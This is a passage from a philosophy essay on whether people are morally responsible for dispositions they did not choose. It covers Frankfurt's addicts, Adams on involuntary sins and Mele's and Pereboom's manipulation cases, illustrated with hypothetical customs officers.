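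Strawson would reply that Ames changed in the way she did because of how she already was. That is true, but it shows only that her responsibility isn't ultimate. He also needs to show that ordinary blame requires ultimate responsibility. He says that without it, punishing people for their acts is exactly as just as punishing them for the colour of their hair. But a reprimand can give Ames a reason to treat the next traveller better, though it can't change her natural hair colour. Strawson could answer that this makes punishment useful without making it deserved. People who hold the moderate view need to say that Ames deserves the reprimand because she could recognise the reason and act on it, not just because it might improve her.

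Strawson supports the requirement of self-creation mainly by appealing to people's ordinary belief in a deep kind of responsibility. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports this requirement and partly contradicts it, so it can't give Strawson the support he needs. Strawson himself notes that people strongly tend to think someone is responsible just because they are fully aware of themselves as facing a choice, even if they had no part in making their character. In *The Bounds of Freedom* he also accepts that, in an important sense, people are fully responsible for what they do. The Basic Argument is therefore much stronger against eternal punishment than against a reprimand.

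Partial change answers Rosen and Levy less completely. Moody-Adams argues that people are responsible for their characters because they are able to act out of character. Levy replies that this ability isn't enough, since they also need a reason to use it. Cole could apologise to a traveller tomorrow, but he sees nothing to apologise for. To hold him responsible for staying hard-hearted, we need to find some occasion, such as a colleague's objection or his own humiliation in front of the queue, when something he already cared about gave him a reason to treat strangers differently. We don't need to find a moment when he chose his values from nothing, or even one when he knew they were wrong.

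## Judging people by the dispositions they have now

Most people who resent a rude official know nothing about the official's past, and they don't think they need to. Philosophers who hold present-state views think this practice is right. They don't look for a free or knowing choice in Cole's childhood, because in their view his responsibility for what he does at the desk depends on what he cares about now. But they have to explain which of a person's desires and habits count as the person's own, because a craving or a tic may reveal nothing about what someone cares about.

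### The willing addict

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do things, such as take a drug or finish some work, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In his terms, a person's will is the desire that actually moves her to act, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, while wanting it never to make him take the drug.

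Frankfurt imagines three addicts who can't resist their cravings. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that although the willing addict couldn't have refrained, he takes the drug freely and may be responsible for doing so, because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control but differ in whether they express themselves in what they do. The two cases therefore distinguish theories that base responsibility on control from theories that base it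 on self-expression.

People can approve of their desires without reflecting on them. Frankfurt notes that someone who wants to be kind, or nasty, may act that way without thinking about it first. Like the willing addict, the three customs officers act unthinkingly from a disposition they are content to have, in their case hardness.

However, real addicts are a poor guide to Frankfurt's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* reports that they refrain from using drugs when a police officer is beside them, turn down drugs in exchange for modest rewards and often stay sober for days or weeks. Readers who blame the willing addict may be picturing someone who could stop, just as people may picture ordinary drunk drivers when they judge Max. If so, their reaction is weak evidence that people who approve of what they do can be responsible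 for it even if they can't control it.

### From desires to values

In 1975, Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. A person could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which of his cravings wins, and adding a third order would only postpone the problem. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters rather than the order of the desire.

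Watson proposed looking at values instead. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. They can conflict with her desires. For example, a mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath while seeing no value in doing it. On Watson's view, a person acts freely when her values determine what she does, and unfreely when her desires move her independently of them.

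Watson held that some of what people absorb from their upbringing is not a value. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may still recoil from it even when he no longer sees anything wrong with it. Boyd is not convinced that travellers deserve courtesy. If he were, his manner at the desk would be a leftover from his training, and on Watson's account it would not show what he values.

Both accounts seem to excuse too much. A father who shouts at his children against his better judgement acts against his values, but few people would excuse him for that reason. Watson acknowledged in a note that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. People also have faults, such as envy, that they would never include in their idea of a good life and may not know they have.

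### Faults that nobody chose

In *Involuntary Sins*, Robert Adams (1985) argues that people are to blame for many involuntary faults, including unjust anger, contempt, ingratitude and the belief that certain people lack rights. He calls these involuntary because a person can't simply stop being angry the way she can stand up. He compares a person to a country, which gets moral credit or discredit from its courts and businesses as well as from its president. In the same way, he thinks, people's moral character includes feelings they never deliberately chose.

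Adams asks you to imagine discovering that you are ungrateful to someone who has made great sacrifices for you, and that you even resent her help because you hate being indebted. A philosopher who relies on tracing will look for something you did earlier that caused your ingratitude. You may have behaved ungratefully in the past, but only because you were already ungrateful. You may have failed to fight the feeling, but you hadn't noticed it, presumably because you cared more about having a good opinion of yourself than about knowing the truth, which is another fault you didn't choose. Strawson would say that a search like this shows nobody is truly responsible. Adams concludes that we shouldn't search for an earlier cause at all, because being ungrateful is already a ground for blame.

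Even when we find an earlier voluntary fault, it may be too small. Adams describes someone who doesn't leave a bad situation in time and ends up bitter and full of racist resentment. Staying was imprudent, but we might have thought it a reasonable gamble if it had turned out well. The racism is much worse than the imprudence, so it is hard to see how the imprudence could account for all the blame. Tiffany made a similar point about the gap between Jeff's plan at fifteen and the firings.

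If people can be to blame for states they didn't choose, someone might ask why they aren't to blame for blindness or a lack of musical talent. Adams tentatively proposes a test for states of mind that are directed at something, as anger is directed at a person. People are directly responsible for such a state if they are responding to data "rich enough" for a fairly adequate ethical appreciation of what it is directed at. Hunger fails the test, and so do many of the feelings of young children, who haven't had enough experience.

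The data need not include any moral teaching. Alan Donagan suggested that an officer brought up in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duty to noncombatants, though a graduate of West Point would be. Adams disagrees, because the officer knows that the noncombatants are human beings, and that knowledge is enough to make him culpable. If he is also a victim of his education, he has a special claim to mercy, but he is still to blame.

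Adams's test does not depend on any choice in Cole's past. At six, Cole may not have known enough about other people for his coldness to count against him. By now he has seen many people embarrassed, and has presumably been embarrassed himself, so Adams would hold him responsible for his contempt. Cole could object that his upbringing left him unable to appreciate the evidence in front of him. Adams allows something like this excuse for people who can't imagine an alternative to an unjust economic system. Cole would find it harder to claim that he can't imagine courtesy to strangers, since he presumably sees other people practise it.

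### Answering for what one notices

Angela Smith (2006), in *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, defends a "rational relations view", on which a person is responsible for something if it reflects their rational judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask them to justify it. The judgement may be hasty or mistaken, and the person need not have chosen the attitude that reflects it. Smith thinks people are also responsible for what they notice and neglect, because this reflects what they think is important.

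It makes sense to ask Cole why he pays no attention to a traveller's embarrassment, whereas it would have made no sense to ask Smith to defend the result of a hearing test she failed at school. T. M. Scanlon holds a similar view. As Levy describes it, people answer for an attitude if an ideally rational person would have it only when she judged that there was enough reason for it.

On these views, the officers can be responsible for being hard without having done anything to become so. Their hardness consists partly in judging that strangers' feelings matter little, and they can be asked to defend that judgement even when they are off duty. According to the strong link thesis, responsibility for an act depends on responsibility for the disposition behind it. Smith and Scanlon don't need that link, because the act and the disposition reflect the same judgement and the officers answer for both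 directly.

It can be hard to tell what someone's judgement is. A manager may sincerely say that junior staff matter as much as senior staff and yet keep forgetting the juniors' names. Smith could say that the manager's forgetting reveals a judgement he doesn't recognise in himself. That is often plausible, but if every lapse revealed a hidden judgement, nobody would ever simply make a slip.

### Forgetting the bourbon

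Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas test ideas about unreflective conduct on a case they call "Bourbon". Randy is leaving home for his office when Al rings to say they are out of bourbon. Randy's route passes a liquor store, and he promises to buy some. On the way he starts thinking about a paper he is writing on omissions, and remembers the bourbon only when he reaches his department. He seems to owe Al an apology. But he never decided to break his promise, and it sounds odd to say that he controlled his forgetting or knew he was doing it.

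The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses cognitive science to explain what may have happened in Randy's mind. On a leading model, the brain maintains a "priority map", which scores each thing a person could attend to by the expected value of attending to it. Processes below the level of the person build the map, and the person then rapidly decides to attend to whatever scores highest. When Randy set out, thoughts about his paper scored highest. As he neared the store, the bourbon's score could have risen above theirs, but it didn't. Much of the research behind this model concerns visual attention, though many scientists think attention to thoughts and memories works similarly.

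Philosophers can draw opposite verdicts from this account. On one view, broadly that of Murray and Vargas, Randy had the control that responsibility requires, because learning keeps priority maps roughly in line with people's aims and so makes attention responsive to reasons. On the other, he may have an excuse, because priority maps are sometimes wrong by the person's own standards. If Randy cared more about keeping his promise than his map indicated, he passed the store in a kind of ignorance, and he would fail the epistemic condition unless that ignorance was his own fault.

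These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Randy could have had control and still been ignorant. Responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge, so his ignorance would excuse him if his map really was wrong and he wasn't to blame for that. On Smith's view, his responsibility depends on whether forgetting the bourbon reflects how little he thought of his promise. If he cared about it and his map just failed to update, the lapse reveals little about him. He might still owe Al an apology, but perhaps only because he promised the bourbon and didn't bring it.

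The excuse would not help the officers. Boyd's training presumably gave faces a low score on his attention map. But he now thinks they deserve a low score, so the map is accurate by his own standards.

### Habits and trained reactions

Forgetting is an omission, but many actions are automatic too. Lumer (2017), in *Automatic Actions*, cites psychologists who say that people consciously control only 5 per cent of their actions. A habitual fare dodger might therefore plead that he slipped past the barrier without intending to. A reckless driver might say that driving is mostly automatic, and that careful drivers are just lucky to have better habits.

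Lumer thinks such pleas mostly fail. An intention can cause an automatic act without occurring at the moment of acting. Professional sprinters start running 50 to 100 milliseconds after the starting shot, but it takes 300 to 500 milliseconds to perceive a signal consciously. They must therefore be acting on an earlier decision to run as soon as the shot came. Lumer concludes that every kind of automatic behaviour he examines is intentional except habits that people acquire naturally, and he thinks people can be responsible even for what they do from those habits.

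Present-state views also need to distinguish habits that reflect a person's values from habits that don't. A bus driver who pulls in at a bus stop while driving his own car shows nothing about what he cares about. The order in which Boyd opens the pockets of a suitcase may not show anything about his values either. But when Boyd ignores the traveller's questions, he does show what he cares about, because he would see nothing wrong with ignoring them if someone pointed it out.

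A habit can also come to reflect someone's values after it has formed. According to research that Lumer cites, people control bad habits best by watching for slips and thinking "don't do it". If a colleague told Boyd that his manner upset people, he could start watching himself. Whether he did would show how much he minded upsetting them, even if the habit had begun only as a drill.

In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) argues that people sometimes meet Frankfurt's conditions without being directly responsible. In Taylor's example, Samantha is on her way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan when she walks past a man slumped in a doorway. She would have stopped if someone hadn't just told her she was late. If she learned this was why she walked on, she would be shocked and would not identify with what she did. Taylor's argument suggests that present approval can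 be shallow if it depends on not knowing why one acted. The argument would help Ames very little, because she knows that she copied the hard officers to win promotion.

### Bad people and blameworthy people

Levy's main objection is that these views confuse being bad with being blameworthy. People can agree that Cole's values are bad and still disagree about whether he is to blame for having them. Levy points out that the philosophers he criticises sometimes accept this distinction, since they don't blame people for faults caused by a passing mental illness.

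Levy's main example is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Afterwards he was dissolute and antisocial. On Scanlon's view, as Levy reads it, a person whose character changes permanently is responsible for his new attitudes if he doesn't reject them, but he isn't responsible if the change is temporary. Levy thinks Gage became disagreeable but not blameworthy. He then imagines a neuroscientist who alters someone's character by removing brain tissue, which she keeps in a fridge. Whether she can reverse the operation may depend on whether the fridge is working. On Scanlon's view, her victim's blameworthiness today would then depend on whether she reverses it soon afterwards.

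The fridge example is a serious problem for Scanlon's appeal to permanence. Other present-state theorists could drop the requirement of permanence and say that attitudes count for as long as the person has them. But then Agule's drugged patient might be to blame for insulting the nurses, if the drug made him despise them. To avoid this, they need some other way to tell when an attitude is the person's own, which they also need when someone has deliberately implanted the attitude.

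Adams would deny that we can think someone thoroughly selfish without blaming him, because he counts thinking so poorly of a person as unspoken blame. He adds that the state should never punish people for their attitudes alone, but that anyone affected by an attitude may reproach them for it. This answers only part of the objection, because Levy isn't talking about punishment either, and he counts people as responsible only if attitudes towards them such as resentment are justified.

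Smith replies that when we morally criticize someone, we do more than grade him, because we call on him to justify himself or admit that he was wrong. She accepts that her view leaves little room for people who are bad but not blameworthy, but she regards this as a merit because it means refusing to treat people as passive victims of their own characters. In a later paper, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), she also defends a single notion of responsibility against David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three.

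Several philosophers, including Smith, also understand blame as a form of moral protest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When Cole tips out the suitcase and ignores the questions, he treats the traveller as someone whose feelings don't count, and the traveller's resentment is a protest against this. The resentment can be legitimate even if Cole never had a fair chance to become different, because he did treat the traveller with contempt. Levy and Shoemaker answer that people can show blameworthy disrespect only if they can understand the moral norms they violate. This objection matters most for people whose upbringing did extreme damage, such as the murderer Robert Harris.

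How far the protest reply succeeds depends on what resentment involves. Rosen thinks that resenting someone partly involves believing that they deserve to suffer. If he is right, it is fair to ask whether Cole could have avoided deserving to suffer, and Levy's objection remains strong. If resentment involves only the thought that Cole showed ill will, the traveller has good reason to feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that both kinds of resentment may exist. Cole could then be a fair target of one kind but not the other, and part of the dispute would be about which kind to call blame.

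### Where tracing reaches the same verdict

Levy's objection is most pressing for people like Cole and Gage, who had little or no part in becoming the way they are. In many other cases, tracing theorists and present-state theorists agree about who is to blame. Both excuse the driver with the spiked tea, tracing theorists because he couldn't have foreseen what the tea would do, and present-state theorists because his driving didn't reflect any lack of concern for other people. Both can also blame Jeff for how he fired his employees. Tracing theorists point to his decision at fifteen and his later chances to change, and present-state theorists point to how little the employees' distress mattered to him at the meeting.

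Tracing theorists and present-state theorists can also agree that Ames is to blame. If she had lost control over her manner by that morning, a tracing theorist would blame her for what she did at the desk because she had spent years making herself hard. To check this, the theorist would have to find out what she was like when she joined the service and what she knew about the effects of copying her colleagues. A present-state theorist would blame her because the traveller's humiliation didn't matter to her, and could check this by watching how she treated the next few people in the queue.

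## Whether values installed by others are the agent's own

How an officer treats the next few travellers may show what she cares about now, but not whether someone implanted those concerns the night before. On a present-state view, the origin of her concerns doesn't affect her responsibility for what she does at the desk. The philosopher Alfred Mele has spent some thirty years constructing manipulation cases in which he thinks the origin of an agent's values clearly does affect responsibility.

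### Beth and Sally

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how she wants to live, and she is sure that long days in the office would spoil her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm for philosophy and supposes that she had grown bored with her old life without noticing. When she reflects on her new values, she approves of them wholeheartedly.

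Beth now meets Frankfurt's conditions for responsibility, because the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*). Mele thinks Beth only appears to govern herself, since the dean and his helpers chose the direction of her life.

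Mele's later pair of cases involves killing, a more serious act than working too hard. De Marco and Cyr quote both cases from his book *Manipulated Agents* (2019) in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024). As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholeheartedly behind it. He freely set out to become wholehearted about it and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the gentlest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but it fits her new values and she sees no good reason to resist it. She kills him that afternoon.

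Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally is not, although similar values moved them both. Mele also reverses the story. In "One Good Day", which Wenzel discusses in a review of *Manipulated Agents*, Chuck wakes up with Sally's values and does something good, and Mele thinks he deserves no praise for it. This version helps Mele's argument because pity can't explain why readers would withhold praise from Chuck, though it might be the only reason they excuse Sally.

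### Mele's historical condition

Mele draws a precise condition from these cases. He holds that a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for the act, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that sort of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the act attracted him.
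4. As a result, either he can't intentionally do otherwise, in the way that Luther supposedly couldn't, or he can, but only with the help of values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the ones it erased.

The last clause reflects Mele's interest in "practically unsheddable" values, which a person can't shed given her actual psychology and the way the world is. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Mele's earlier work allows people to be autonomous with values they had no part in acquiring, provided they can shed them. If Sally could shed Chuck's values when she wakes up, keeping them would be partly her own doing. But she can't, and nothing remains of her old values that could help her resist.

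The clause about long-standing values also matters. Mele thinks his most powerful cases are those in which the victim had worked to become a certain sort of person. The psychologists give Sally a bad character and also remove a good one for which she deserved credit.

Mele calls his view externalism because it makes responsibility depend partly on facts outside the person's present psychology. He requires that a person lack a certain kind of past, but not that she have any past at all, because he can't rule out that a being who came into existence a moment ago with a full set of values could be responsible for its first act.

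The condition is also narrow. Boyd's training took months rather than a night, and he could have quit. Cole had no long-standing values for his parents to erase. Neither officer meets all four clauses, so the condition doesn't excuse them. That doesn't show they are responsible, because Mele describes one way to escape responsibility and allows for others.

Mele describes another case. Mickey is a nice little boy who is just becoming old enough to be responsible for some of what he does. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mickey was never responsible for his old values, so he falls outside the four clauses, but Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey had learned from the results of his behaviour and so had some control over what he valued. His new values are also very different from the old ones, and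 he would probably not have been unkind without the manipulators.

Michael McKenna disagrees with Mele about such children. They have no control over the values they start with, so he thinks it makes no difference to their first responsible acts how they acquired those values. The content of the values may matter, because some are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency. This disagreement matters to Cole's case. If Mele is right, Mickey is excused partly because he was already turning into someone nicer, and we have no reason to think that Cole was. If McKenna is right, we should ask whether the values Cole's parents taught him left him able to recognise moral reasons.

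### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza have a more demanding historical view, because they require the process behind an act, or "mechanism", to be the person's own. Sally may meet their other requirement, responsiveness to reasons, since she kills George only because she thinks she can get away with it. If she does meet it but isn't responsible, that would have to be because the mechanism isn't hers.

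According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza object to Frankfurt's theory on the ground that brainwashing or subliminal advertising could bring a person's desires into line with his desires about them. They think that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This doesn't require an announcement or a decision. It requires certain beliefs about oneself, and Mele quotes three conditions:

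- The person sees herself as an agent, whose choices and actions have effects in the world.
- She sees herself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, when she acts from that mechanism.
- She bases these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Most people presumably come to meet these conditions as children, by seeing what their actions do and how others respond. The evidence requirement makes the account historical, at least if basing the beliefs on evidence "in an appropriate way" includes learning from the results of one's past actions.

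One objection is that brainwashers who can install values could install these beliefs too. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom recalls arguing in 2001 that manipulators could cause someone to satisfy all the conditions of ownership. If the victim still seemed not to be responsible, a lack of ownership could not be the reason. Pereboom adds that Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge that such manipulation is possible.

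They could insist that an implanted belief is never appropriately based on evidence. The account would then depend heavily on how someone acquired her view of herself, and Mele doubts that this matters so much. His character Phil has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target of praise or blame. He is nevertheless a kind man who gives time and money to good causes. One night, surgeons implant the belief that he is a fair target after all. The next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to deny him that credit. It would be just as odd to deny Phil credit for the weekends before the operation, when he did the same work but thought nobody deserved any.

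The surgeons changed Phil's beliefs about responsibility but not his values, whereas the psychologists changed Sally's values and could have left her view of herself as a responsible agent unchanged. If Sally has an excuse and Phil doesn't need one, her excuse probably comes from the change to her values rather than from her beliefs about her own agency. That favours Mele's condition over Fischer and Ravizza's.

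### Beth's ill will

Talbert thinks Beth can be to blame for acting on her implanted values, but he accepts that some victims of manipulation are not to blame for what they do. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, Chinese scientists brainwash American soldiers so that they speak and move in certain ways, whatever they want or value. These soldiers have an excuse, and so might someone in whom scientists had implanted a single overwhelming urge. Talbert borrows an example from Warren Quinn, who imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw, though he had no interest in music or news and didn't mind silence. Someone who acts on such an urge sees nothing in favour of what he does, so the act may reveal little about his attitudes. But the urge would be just as strange if a head cold had caused it. The excuse depends on the person's condition when he acts, so it doesn't support a historical view.

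Beth isn't like this, because she acts for what she takes to be good reasons. Suppose her new zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately to slow down Ann's research. She has decided that Ann's safety matters less than her own success. Talbert follows P. F. Strawson in understanding blame as a response to the good or ill will people show one another, and Beth has shown Ann ill will. Talbert argues that if we tell Ann not to blame Beth, we are asking Ann to think of a cool and deliberate injury as if it were an accident or an attack by a wild animal.

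Mele could agree that Beth's act expresses ill will but deny that the will is really hers. Talbert replies that it can't belong to anyone else, because the implanted values are the only ones she has and they explain her actions in the normal way, by shaping her judgements about what to do. Someone might still doubt that the woman who woke up is Beth. Talbert thinks this doubt would matter if we wanted her to repay Beth's debts, but not if she has just stolen something from us.

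He also asks how long the excuse lasts. It is hard to believe that Beth could live for ten years after the brainwashing without once deserving praise or blame. Mele has sometimes written that such victims are not responsible "for a time", and his condition covers only very recent manipulation. But Beth is content with her values from the first morning, and if she reviews them later, she will use standards the brainwashers gave her. Mele needs to explain what she gains over the years that she lacked at the start. Perhaps her own experience gradually gives her reasons that the brainwashers didn't choose. That would help in some cases, but Beth is content and might never find a reason to change.

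Mele's best response may be to shorten the time that the victim has the implanted values. In some of his cases, the manipulators restore the victim's old values soon after the act. If they restored Sally's an hour after she killed George, she would be gentle again and horrified by what she had done, and few people would want to blame her. McKenna thinks a present-state theorist can explain this. If someone does wrong and then falls into a coma, there is no point in blaming her, but she was still blameworthy when she acted. The same could be true of Sally. Khoury also explains reactions to manipulation partly by the change in the person, rather than by a historical condition on responsibility for the original act.

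These explanations show why we wouldn't blame the restored Sally, but many people also excuse her while she is still killing George. In *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020), his contribution to a symposium on Mele's book, Gunnar Björnsson acknowledges that if Mele is right about such cases, they are a problem for any account that considers only what people are like and what they do as a result.

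Talbert also questions whether Chuck is so different from Beth. Chuck took steps to become a wholehearted killer, but only someone who already found that life attractive would have taken them. If Chuck must be responsible for becoming such a killer, it seems he must also be responsible for having wanted to become one, which restarts the regress from Strawson's Basic Argument. Talbert concludes that Chuck had no more power over how he started out than Beth had over her brainwashing.

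This objection is stronger against views that require people to have formed their own values than against Mele's. Mele says only that nobody suddenly replaced Chuck's values with their opposites, not that Chuck must have chosen his first inclinations. But his condition assumes that Sally was responsible for her old values, so he can't avoid the question of how anyone comes to be responsible for a character.

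### The Ann who never chose

McKenna claims only that cases like Beth's haven't refuted the present-state view, not that the view is right. He suggests several reasons why people may be too quick to excuse her. Ann worked to become the person she is, so she, unlike Beth, is responsible for having her values. This could make Ann seem more responsible for her present acts even if Beth is equally responsible for hers. The dean also seriously wronged Beth. Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that we can recognise this without excusing what Beth does next, though it may be a reason to go easy on her. Mele sometimes asks readers to imagine that the victim is the sweetest person they know, such as a grandmother. McKenna replies that we often have good reasons not to blame our grandmothers, even when they deserve it.

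He then introduces a second workaholic, Ann\*. Her parents were obsessive professors. She followed them around, copied their values and accepted their opinions about what was good, without ever seriously considering whether she agreed. She now can't shed those values, just as Ann can't shed hers. Nobody forced them on her, so she passes Mele's kind of test, but she was hardly more active than Beth in acquiring them.

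Suppose that brainwashers now replace Ann\*'s values too. If this would excuse what she does next, it can't be because they destroyed a character she had built. McKenna suggests that they would have taken away her opportunity to shape her own values, which she had always had but never used. He finds this explanation appealing, but it supports a stronger requirement than Mele's, because it implies that a responsible person must have had that opportunity, not just that nobody has tampered with her.

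The drawback of this stronger requirement, as McKenna recognises, is that it isn't clear how many people have had the opportunity to assess the values they act on, and those who had it often knew little about where their choices would lead. Ames had this opportunity, and Boyd probably had some of it before he joined the service. It is uncertain whether Cole ever did, and many people are like him. A historical view as narrow as Mele's doesn't threaten ordinary people's responsibility, but it makes it harder to explain why sudden brainwashing should matter so much more than the slow absorption of values.

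The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the more general reply that McKenna made to Beth's case in 2004. Beth acquired her values strangely, but everyone acquires values in ways they don't fully control. If that doesn't excuse the rest of us, perhaps it doesn't excuse her. But the comparison could also suggest that the rest of us have an excuse if Beth does.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, who doubts that anyone has the free will that blame requires, builds an argument on that second comparison. He is concerned with what he calls basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. His argument describes four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and earlier causes determine that he will:

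- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by a radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would eventually reason in this way. They don't interfere again.
- **Case 3:** Nobody has programmed Plum. Social and cultural influences determined his character, and he reasons as he does because of it.
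- **Case 4:** Plum is an ordinary human being in a universe where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. In his current version of Case 1, Plum wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and that desire is not irresistible. He would have refrained from killing White in some situations where his reasons were different. His decision to kill White is in character, because he is often selfish, though he sometimes does the right thing when he has little to gain by doing wrong.

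Pereboom thinks it is clear that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He argues that Case 2 doesn't differ from it in any way that matters to responsibility, since programming someone decades in advance seems no better than pressing a button today. Nor does it seem to matter if a community shapes Plum instead of neuroscientists, as in Case 3, or if the causes are ordinary, as in Case 4. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases. If determinism is true, the same goes for everyone.

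By itself, the argument shows at most that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. Pereboom argues separately that we would lack the free will responsibility requires even if determinism were false. For people who act from dispositions, the step to Case 3 is perhaps the most important. Cole's parents raised him to be hard, but no one ever tampered with his brain. If Plum has an excuse in Case 3 because his surroundings determined his character, it would be difficult to deny one to Cole, and then to Ames.

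In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna (2014) traces manipulation arguments back to earlier writers. In 1963, Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who has wired someone up to an instrument and can produce any volition in him by pushing a button, including the volition to pull a trigger. Taylor called the result a perfect description of a puppet. The two main premises of such arguments are that the manipulated person isn't responsible, and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose acts have determining causes. Critics who look for a relevant difference give what McKenna calls a soft-line reply, and those who insist that the manipulated person is responsible give a hard-line reply.

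### Looking for a difference

Most soft-line replies begin with Case 1. If neuroscientists directly produced each of Plum's mental states, one after another, he might not be an agent at all. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, and several others have developed such objections. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when manipulators act directly on Plum, their activity becomes part of the causal process leading to the killing. Because that process runs through other agents, it deviates in a way that keeps it from being an exercise of Plum's own intentional agency, an effect that ordinary deterministic causes don't have. The published version (2025) limits the argument to Case 1.

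Pereboom revised the case to meet such worries. Bad news about something beyond our control often makes us behave worse, and a disgusting smell can make us judge other people more harshly, but we still count as agents and the reasoning is still ours. The button in Case 1 has a similar effect on Plum. The neuroscientists work out that it will take exactly 15 "egoistic strength units" to make Plum decide to kill White, and since units are expensive, they supply no more. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so he would have let her live. The effect is therefore not irresistible, and his reasoning still responds to circumstances.

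Eddy Nahmias suggested another difference. When we read about manipulators, we assume they would try harder if their first attempt looked likely to fail, so Plum seems bound to kill White. In Case 4, by contrast, a slightly kinder Plum might have spared him. Pereboom answers by adding that the neuroscientists' equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

These revisions make it harder to find a relevant difference, but they also make it less obvious that Plum has an excuse. A selfish man who briefly becomes a little more selfish, and who would have spared his victim in a better mood, sounds like many real murderers. Pereboom expects some readers to waver here, and reminds them that the neuroscientists calculated that 15 units would guarantee the killing and then supplied exactly 15. But a compatibilist denies that such a guarantee is enough to excuse anyone, so the reminder will mostly persuade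 people who already find determinism threatening.

Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible in Case 1, because the mechanism isn't his own, but can be in Case 2, where the neuroscientists do all their work at the start of his life. Pereboom replies that Plum owns his reasoning as much in Case 1, despite the momentary push, as in Case 2. Otherwise, people who behave badly after their team loses would not own their reasoning either.

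Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulators. William Lycan and others have proposed that responsibility requires the absence of intentional manipulation, which would separate the first two cases from the last two. Gideon Yaffe offers a reason why manipulators might matter. He imagines someone who confines a child to a dark room to make him docile, and another child confined in the same way by misfortune. If the first child began to develop a will of his own, his captor would correct it, whereas the second would just turn out differently. Yaffe concludes that manipulators leave their victims with fewer possible lives than neutral causes do.

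De Marco and Cyr doubt that this explains Sally's excuse. Her psychologists could have died as soon as they finished implanting Chuck's values, leaving nobody to make sure she acted as they planned, and she would still seem unfree. They also describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values in the same way. Like Sally, she then kills her neighbour. Many people think she and Sally have the same excuse, even though nobody manipulated Natalie.

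What De Marco and Cyr call bypassing views can treat Sally and Natalie alike. On these views, the relevant fact is that the new values arrived without passing through the person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain what she values. Mele's condition belongs to this family. But bypassing can't be enough for an excuse, because small influences bypass these capacities all the time. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him that give him a resistible urge to eat one, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the messages or arose normally.

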